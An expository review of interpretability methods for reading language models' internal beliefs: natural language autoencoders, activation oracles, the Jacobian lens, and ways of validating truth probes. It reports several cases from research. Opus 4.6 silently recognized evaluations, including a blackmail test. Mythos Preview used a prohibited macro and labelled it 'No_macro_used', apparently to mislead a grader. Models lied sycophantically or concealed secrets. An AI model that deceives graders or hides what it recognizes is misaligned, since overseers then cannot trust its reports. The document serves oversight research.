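Some descriptions do capture information the model uses. In one experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and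 the effect was larger than a random change produced. However, the set-up was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce Opus's original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model can't or won't state. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text. The researchers had the right answers to check against, so the descriptions can't have been mere invention.

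### Why good rebuilding does not prove a description true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, essentially object that an NLA's description can identify an activation without explaining it, as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Rebuilding an activation from its description tests whether the description has enough information to pick out that activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar tool. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

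*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives strong evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while making false claims about the text. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's honest guesses about each text and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. (For a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.) After training, the NLA with the honest start reached an FVE of 0.70 and the one with the false start reached 0.68, but a judge model rated 99.3 percent of the second NLA's claims as implausible, meaning untrue of the text. Even with the honest start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 percent as reconstruction improved.

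One likely reason is that most of the score comes from the last part of a description, which is about the final token. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's guesses reached an FVE of 0.67. A description can therefore score well even if it is wrong about nearly everything except the final word.

These were small NLAs with little training data. The one for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. Of its claims, 64 percent of those about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. Its FVE was only 0.61, so a better reconstruction score doesn't reliably indicate a more truthful NLA.

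Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Rebuilding the activations from the altered descriptions worked only slightly less well, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Deleting a true claim hurt rebuilding more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a single claim was true. True claims also recurred more often across neighbouring tokens, so the researchers trust recurring themes and discount details that appear only once.

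All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but there is no such check for a claim that the model suspects a trick. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding statements that the text confirms and penalizing ones it contradicts. They did this only in a short final phase of training, because doing it throughout made the descriptions vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead changed the rebuilding objective, which slowed the growth of invented claims during training. Both results are encouraging, but relying on them for claims about a model's beliefs again depends on easy-to-hard generalization, from claims that people can check to ones that they can't.

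### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the NLA in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, partly to check whether the model recognized tests without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured this across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a response if a language model judged that at least one of its descriptions showed recognition of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent of them.

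The tool measured test recognition above five percent in 10 of the 16 evaluations. Opus never said it was being tested in seven of those ten, and it said so more than five percent of the time in only one evaluation, which gave it the chance to blackmail an engineer. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark, 16 percent on a test of destructive actions and under 1 percent in ordinary use.

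Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. When they pushed Opus's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, its measured recognition of tests rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, and recognition fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried, although some differences were within noise.

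This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little on their own, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 could only have raised them. The tool also missed cases in the blackmail evaluation, where it detected recognition less often than Opus stated it. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. The judge also counted some weak cases as positive, such as a description that called a prompt consistent with a benchmark's task format, which doesn't amount to a belief that someone is testing the model.

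Most of these cases also aren't divergences in the strict sense. Nobody had asked Opus whether it was being tested, so it gave no stated answer that the reading could contradict. Asking it afterwards would produce an answer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might then combine clues it hadn't used at the time, or answer dishonestly.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, comes closer to a lie. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone who reads the script can see that the model used a macro, but the motive the NLA described can't be checked against the text.

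### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer any question a researcher asks about another model's activations, whereas an NLA's description isn't guided by a question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle from a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. The researchers scale the recorded activations to match the size of the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, then add them there.

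The roughly one million training examples were of three types. The first was questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it required. The second was yes-or-no classification questions, including "Is this statement true?", so an oracle can classify statements as a truth probe does and then answer follow-up questions. The third was predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations. Any text can be used for this third type, so its training data is unlimited.

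Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Others adapted their answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions identified the gender 91 percent of the time, but only 65 percent when trained with a different learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

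*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) reports attempts to use the published oracles for safety work. About half of the answers to 77 questions about a model's reasoning were too vague to be useful. The paper's main objection is *text inversion*, in which an oracle trained to recover nearby words can answer many questions from those words alone, as any reader of the transcript could.

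They therefore built tasks in which the oracle couldn't rely on nearby words. In one, Qwen3-32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and the researchers chose 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another, the model had changed some of its answers to suit the user without mentioning it. The oracle separated these from uninfluenced answers with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a probe. This comparison favors the probe, which the researchers scored on its own training data, and it used only 20 prompts.

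Another problem is that an oracle's correct answer may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. This affects the cases where a model may know more than it says. For example, Qwen3 models have learned about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. An oracle made from the same model has learned the same facts, and its training seems to have loosened the censorship. It sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

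The oracles did better on some simpler tasks. When Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the text showed any change. The later *Building better activation oracles* reports that improved training made oracles substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable.

### Words a model is disposed to use

Gurnee and colleagues took a different route in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their *Jacobian lens* needs no second language model. It estimates how a small change to an activation h at a given layer would affect the model's last layer, now and at later tokens. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for that layer, and the lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

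lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are those the activation would make the model more likely to produce, on average across contexts, though they may not appear in the actual answer.

In safety evaluations of Claude models, the list sometimes included "fake" and "fictional" when the output didn't mention a test. Removing those representations could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This is stronger evidence than a description alone, because it shows that the model's unstated recognition of the test affected its behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick".

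The lens has serious limits for checking a particular claim. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, and seeing "fake" in its list of words doesn't show what the model represents as fake. It also finds only what a model could readily put into words. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude could still recall simple facts when the researchers suppressed the representations it finds, so a model can have access to a fact that the lens doesn't show.

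### What is gained and lost compared with a probe

The strongest argument for descriptions is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Nobody would have trained a probe for "the user's first language is Russian" in advance. AI agents with an NLA also found the Haiku model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without seeing the model's training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents without an NLA.

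A description of an activation is much harder to score than a truth probe's output. A probe gives a number, which researchers can compare with known answers to get an error rate. A description needs a judge to split it into claims and rate each one, and the judge makes mistakes too. Rewording a question shifted the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles by as much as 10 percent. Because a verbalizer or an oracle is a full language model, it can draw conclusions the original model never drew. A linear probe has little room for invention because it only computes a weighted sum. Verbalizers and oracles also take far more compute than a probe. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running one on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

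Descriptions may also do little to explain why an answer was wrong. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and asked a judge to decide, from the NLA's description, whether the hint had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. Researchers can find that answer directly by removing the hint and asking again.

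## Checking that the reading tracks truth

A tool for reading activations can correctly classify every claim a researcher tries and still be tracking something other than truth, such as how familiar the claim is or whether a character in the prompt believes it. Researchers therefore need to test what the tool is tracking before they compare its readings with the model's stated answers.

Two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief:

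- Accuracy: the reading is mostly right on claims where the researcher knows the answer and has good reason to think the model does too.
- Coherence: readings of related claims fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high score, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording a claim shouldn't change its score.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading works across subjects.
- Use: the model's output depends on the representation, roughly as a person's actions depend on their beliefs.

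All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes from the outside work badly on language models. An economist, for example, can ask a person for the probability x of some event and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event 70 percent likely expects 79 cents for answering 0.7 and only 70 cents for claiming certainty, so an honest answer earns the most on average. A language model can't collect the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Cleverer prompts don't solve the problem either, because, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, everything in a prompt, including the attempt to get a sincere answer, is context that the model can base its response on.

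### Accuracy, and what the wording gives away

The accuracy of a reading matters only on suitable claims. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. This rules out test claims such as "humans have free will" or "string theory is the correct framework for quantum gravity", although people would like to know how a model represents them. On the settled claims that remain, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists.

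The wording of the claims is one such property, and researchers can measure how much it gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trains a simple classifier that never sees the model's activations. It gets only counts of short sequences of letters and words in each statement. Its accuracy is the *floor*, and a probe that doesn't beat the floor hasn't shown that the activations contain anything beyond the wording. The gap between the floor and a perfect score is the *headroom*, so a probe's accuracy can be restated as the share of the headroom it recovers:

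share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

Garg computed floors for the statements that Marks and Tegmark used for their truth directions. The floor was 0.46 for plain statements about cities, no better than guessing, but 0.99 for statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements. The numbers in these comparisons determine whether they are true, so a classifier can learn which number words go with "true" in each position. Near-perfect accuracy on a test set of this kind is therefore almost no evidence that a probe tracks truth.

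Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because the wording cues usually don't carry over. This table compares Garg's floors with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for their difference-of-means probes on two sizes of LLaMA-2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish-English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
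| cities, with and without "not" | translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first row is strong evidence that the probes track truth. The spelling of number words doesn't help anyone decide whether a Spanish word means "dog", yet the probes still recovered 94 percent of the headroom.

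In the last row, the cue from training is still present but predicts the wrong label. A high number followed by a low one makes "larger than" true and "smaller than" false, so the wording classifier got every statement wrong. The 13B probe did nearly as badly. It had apparently learned something close to "the first number is bigger", which matched truth throughout its training data. The 70B probe was only slightly better than guessing. Training on both datasets removes this cue, because each order of numbers then appears equally often in true and false statements. A similar reversal explains at least the floor in the third row. The negated dataset repeats each pair of city and country with the opposite label, so any pair the classifier had memorized pushed it toward the wrong answer.

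Beating the simple classifier is still a modest achievement, because that classifier has no knowledge of the world. On the city statements, where truth and likelihood are closely correlated, a probe could close most of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score by detecting how likely the text is. A stricter baseline would include the model's own probability for the text.

The method can cast more doubt on other probes. Earlier researchers reported that probes could identify a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a chat model's activations with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but Garg's wording classifier reached 92 to 98 percent on the same conversations. Language models had played the users in that dataset, and what they wrote revealed the attributes they were assigned. The probes may still have found a real representation of the user, but their accuracy isn't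 evidence that they did.

### Coherence and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed a basic test of coherence, which is handling negation. Its training data had sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, and accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Training the probes on some negated sentences from other topics didn't fix the problem.

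A linear probe can have the same problem, depending on the layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to 0, rather than the 0.5 expected from chance, so the probes still separated the two groups almost perfectly but had them the wrong way round. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation correctly.

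The paper explains the flip with two directions. Along the general truth direction, true statements score high whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, true statements score high if they are affirmative and low if they are negated. (In an early layer, that might amount to whether the city and the country belong together.) A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart, so its score mixes them. Let g be the contribution of the general direction and q that of the polarity direction:

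- A true affirmative statement scores g + q, and a false one scores −g − q.
- A true negated statement scores g − q, and a false one scores −g + q.

If g = 1 and q = 2, "Paris is in France" scores 3 and "Paris is not in Australia" scores −1, although both are true. If g = 2 and q = 1, they score 3 and 1, and the probe gets both right. The measurements fit this explanation. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, they explained roughly 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity direction. *Truth is Universal* examined layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, which now looks more like a stage in the computation than a fixed property of the model.

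So accuracy on plain statements is a poor guide to which layer to use. A researcher who had only those statements could choose layer 5 without realizing it was a mistake.

Coherence covers more than negation. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the reading for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" to be consistent with the readings for its two halves, and the reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" to match the one for "the dog is to the left of the cup". These tests are especially useful because they don't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but probabilities of 0.9 for both "even" and "odd" are plainly wrong.

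### Why consistency does not single out truth

Contrast-Consistent Search tries to use coherence to find the truth direction in the first place, with a loss that rewards confident and opposite scores for "Yes" and "No". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies this loss perfectly, although Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features other than truth would.

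The proof uses a probe built from any property h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has more than ten words. The probe gives the "Yes" version of each question probability h and the "No" version probability 1 − h.

1. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
2. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.
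3. The combined verdict is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

The loss is as low as it can be, and the verdict on every question is just whether it has more than ten words.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for ordinary probabilities. One can reverse any probe's verdict on a question by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The pairs add up to 1.1 and 0.9, so they are equally inconsistent. They are also equally confident, provided the confidence term treats values near 1 like values near 0. (The original term didn't, for no particular reason, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.) Reversing verdicts therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and by choosing which questions to reverse, one can turn the probe into any classifier.

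The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a weighted sum of activations could produce them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds, mainly using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task of judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. They first added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. The label-free methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. Two of them, the first principal component and a clustering method, had learned to detect which word had been added. With Contrast-Consistent Search, the result depended on the probe's random starting weights, and in a substantial number of the 50 runs the probe classified the two words perfectly.

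The next experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and gave her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL gave similar results, but only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

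The experiment shows that the probes missed the truth, but not that they found a representation of what Alice believes. The prompt stated Alice's view as "positive" or "negative" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so the probes might only have detected whether the two words matched, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

A third experiment makes simple word-matching a less likely explanation. In the prompt's few examples, a character named Alice sorted texts by topic and deliberately mislabeled every text about a company because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer for the final text. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search runs gave Alice's wrong answer when that text was about a company and the right answer otherwise. The other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

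Burns has argued that a model probably has only a few truth-like features, so researchers could find them all and work out which is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of those representations would be about as consistent as knowledge. Their argument seems right, and it means more logical tests won't fix the problem, since a well-informed character's opinions can pass them too.

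Logistic regression with labels did well in all of these experiments. Labels differ from Alice's opinion whenever she is wrong, so they can rule out a probe that tracks her opinion, but only on questions where somebody knows she is wrong.

### Uniformity across kinds of truth

A probe is most useful on subjects it wasn't trained on, and using it there would be justified if the model represented truth the same way across subjects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but much later for arithmetic such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes also transferred less well as statements took more steps to check. A layer chosen using simple facts may therefore be too early for claims the model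 has to work out.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether a model represents different kinds of truth in the same way. The researchers collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. This breadth is surprising, since a fictional statement can be true only within its story.

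The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was *sycophantic lying*, in which the model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions without any context to get its usual answers. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who had already picked an option. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's option. For comparison, they used cases with the same biography and question in which the user picked a different option and the model kept its original answer.

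For the second kind, *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers counted false statements as honest and true ones as lies. This labeling is debatable, and it makes the probes' failure harder to interpret. A probe that perfectly tracked whether statements were true would get an AUROC of 0 here instead of 1. A score near 0.55 suggests the probes tracked neither the truth of the statements nor the user's expectations very well in this context.

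A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. The researchers conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. This is possible, but the joint probe must score true statements as honest in most of the data and as lies in the expectation-inverted part, so it can't simply be detecting truth. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so the probe might also be combining several narrower signals, each useful for some of the datasets.

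The failures do have a tidy geometric explanation. The usual measure of whether two probes point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them, but it gives equal weight to every number in an activation, including those that barely change from one text to another. The researchers instead weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

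Suppose one probe has weights (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. If the first number in the activations has 100 times the variance of the second and the two vary independently, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the probes will agree on most texts. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. But computing it for a new domain requires a probe trained on labeled examples from that domain, so we can use it to explain why a probe failed but not to show that one works on questions nobody can answer.

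Post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into a chat assistant, seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the factual types detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B without post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This comparison doesn't prove that the altered geometry causes sycophancy. Whatever the cause, the drop matters because people most want an independent reading when answers are sycophantic, and a probe tested only on plain facts is least reliable then.

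No probe could be fully uniform, whatever data it was trained on. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, applies an argument from the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. An example is the sentence "This probe classifies this sentence as false", which is true if the probe classifies it as false and false if the probe classifies it as true. The probe gets it wrong either way, so no probe can be right about every possible sentence. This matters much less for claims about cities or medicines, which don't mention the probe.

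### Whether the answer depends on the direction

A probe can be accurate, coherent and fairly uniform while reading a representation that the model never uses. Researchers can test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that the recommendation depends on the representation.

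Such tests are harder for truth than for, say, grammar. If researchers change a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But what a model does with a true belief depends on other factors, such as its aim. More accurate beliefs would help both a model trying to inform someone and one trying to deceive them, but their outputs would be quite different.

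Researchers can intervene by adding a direction or by removing it. Marks and Tegmark added theirs, and it changed the model's answers about whether statements were true. That shows the direction can influence an answer, but not that the answer normally depends on it. Removing it is a better test of dependence. If u is the truth direction scaled to length 1, the usual method subtracts an activation's component along it:

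x′ = x − (x · u)u

Removing the component along a truth direction of (1, 0) from an activation of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The model's answer should change if it depended on the 3, but not if it depended only on the 4.

In the LessWrong post *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. They then judged 41 to 89 percent of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500 to be true, up from 3 to 6 percent without the persona. Although the truth probes shifted the same way, removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. A probe placed where the model produces its answer correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the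 effect. The result is preliminary and covers only linear probes, and Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less so of the mechanism.

If this holds up, the persona changes the reading and the answer by largely separate routes. The reading could then predict the answer without doing much to cause it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a related result, in which adding domain-specific directions made the models more confident in correct answers, but adding the general direction slightly worsened performance.

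Redundancy may explain part of this. The same paper reports five general truth directions, at right angles to one another, that all classified statements well across domains. A model could lose one or two of these and still have the same information available, so a small effect from removal doesn't prove that its answers are produced without using truth representations. It does mean that researchers can't assume the answer depends on the particular direction they found. If it doesn't, a mismatch between that direction's reading and the answer isn't evidence that the model drew on its internal belief and then stated something else.

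### Reading truth or reading belief

All the checks so far have scored readings against what is true, because researchers know that but don't know what the model believes. Checking for lies, however, requires knowing the model's beliefs. On easy facts, those beliefs nearly always match the truth, so researchers can't tell which of the two a probe is tracking.

A probe that tracks truth and a probe that tracks a model's beliefs will disagree when the model believes something false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that developers control a model's training data and prompts, so they could in principle give it terrible beliefs. Suppose they trained a model on thousands of documents claiming that Canberra is in New Zealand, until it answered questions and planned trips accordingly. A probe that tracks belief should classify the claim as true. A probe that classified it as false would match the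 facts but would wrongly flag a lie whenever the model sincerely repeated the claim.

Role-play offers an easier way to separate what a model asserts from what it represents as true, because a prompt can change the assertions without retraining. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a model playing Aristotle, who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun, changes only its output or also what it represents as true. A forum post with the same title describes the main comparison, between two groups of statements that cover the same topics and are false today. People of the persona's time believed only the statements in the first group. A probe that tracks present-day truth should score both groups low, while one that follows the persona should score the first group higher. The researchers induced the personas in four ways, from light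 to heavy, and also tested the models' behaviour so they didn't rely on the probe alone.

In Ghosh's experiment the readings followed the persona. The model may have come to accept, for the length of the conversation, what a scholar in 1500 would have accepted. This is possible, since models learn from their prompts. Alternatively, the probe may measure what the current speaker would call true, which would make it less useful for detecting lies. If a model took on the role of someone who sincerely holds a false view, the reading and the stated answer would agree, and the comparison would not reveal the false answer, even if the model gave the correct one as soon as it dropped the role.

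### Whether there are beliefs to read

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the search is misguided, because no internal state of a language model is a belief. Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at a fundamental level is predict sequences of words.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, not for holding true beliefs, yet people track the truth at least some of the time because it helps. Predicting text could work the same way. A model that represents which city is in which country will predict travel writing better than one that doesn't. Whether models do this is an empirical question that "it only predicts words" doesn't settle. This seems to be the best reply available, though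 it shows only that beliefs are possible. Herrmann and Levinstein are open to finding that no representation meets their standards, in which case they think talking of beliefs wouldn't be very useful. They set aside separate objections about whether a model's words refer to anything or express an intention to communicate.

Research on how models work suggests a more specific objection. The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares the search for a model's real opinion to asking what a book really thinks when page 5 recommends pizza and page 17 recommends pasta. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly held that a state that doesn't fit with a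 person's other beliefs isn't really a belief.

If Batson is right, a probe trained on statements might read the mechanism that confirms statements and miss the one that supplies facts when the model answers an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for a similar case, in which a model that tracks truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them that a probe could find.

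Farquhar and colleagues take a more practical approach. Something in a model's weights lets it repeatedly make successful predictions, and they want access to that, whatever philosophers call it. This is enough for finding out what a model knows, but the model would also need to have beliefs to count as a liar.

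## Measuring a divergence and sorting its causes

To measure a divergence, researchers compare the result from a probe that has passed these checks with the answer from the model's output. They can obtain that answer in several ways, which don't always agree.

### Getting the stated answer

For a yes-or-no question, the quickest method is to use the rescaled probabilities of "yes" and "no", as with the Sting question. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.4. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is √0.4, or about 0.63.

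These probabilities can misrepresent what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full text answer. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two differed on 51.4 percent of questions for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and the text answers were more accurate (41.0 percent against 34.9). For three Mistral models, the mismatch was 9 to 15 percent. Chat models often begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the letter probabilities then mean little. These models are old, but the check is still worth doing because it only requires reading some answers.

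Researchers can also sample many answers as text and count how many are correct, but grading them with simple rules produces errors. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) mainly used a rule that accepts any answer containing the right name. If the right name is Edward Hopper, "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" is counted as correct.

Researchers can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of "true", usually written P(True), or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Tran took several of these measurements on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. When the user simply asked for the answer again, the model's stated confidence fell, the probability of its answer text often rose, and P(True) barely changed. Because the model has no single "confidence" to compare with a probe, researchers should choose a measure before they see the results.

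Each claim also needs a neutral answer and a pressured one, as in the MASK benchmark. Pressure should give the model a motive but no evidence that could change its belief, so Ren and colleagues avoided phrases like "new evidence suggests" in their pressure prompts.

### Comparing verdicts on the same claim

Suppose a researcher asks a model for Sting's occupation, and it gives "singer" a probability of 0.4 and "musician" 0.35. Sting is both, but the probability is split between the two words, so neither number is the model's confidence in a claim. A probe could correctly score "Sting is a singer" and "Sting is a musician" both near 1. The apparent divergence comes from comparing the probe's score for a claim with the probability of the next word. Asking "Is Sting a singer?" instead removes it.

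A published divergence score has a similar problem. Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, trained a truth probe on sparse autoencoder features and used it twice on each question. T is the score at the end of a neutral prompt that proposes the correct answer. F is the average score over an explanation that the model writes after a user has asserted a wrong answer. They rescaled T and F to have the same mean and spread across the test questions, and subtracted:

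H = T − F

A high H should mean that the model represents the truth when asked neutrally and moves away from it under pressure. But T concerns one claim, while an explanation may discuss the right answer, the wrong answer and the user. Both scores also come from activations, so F isn't a stated answer. Because of the rescaling, an H of 0 means only that the two scores are equally far from their own averages.

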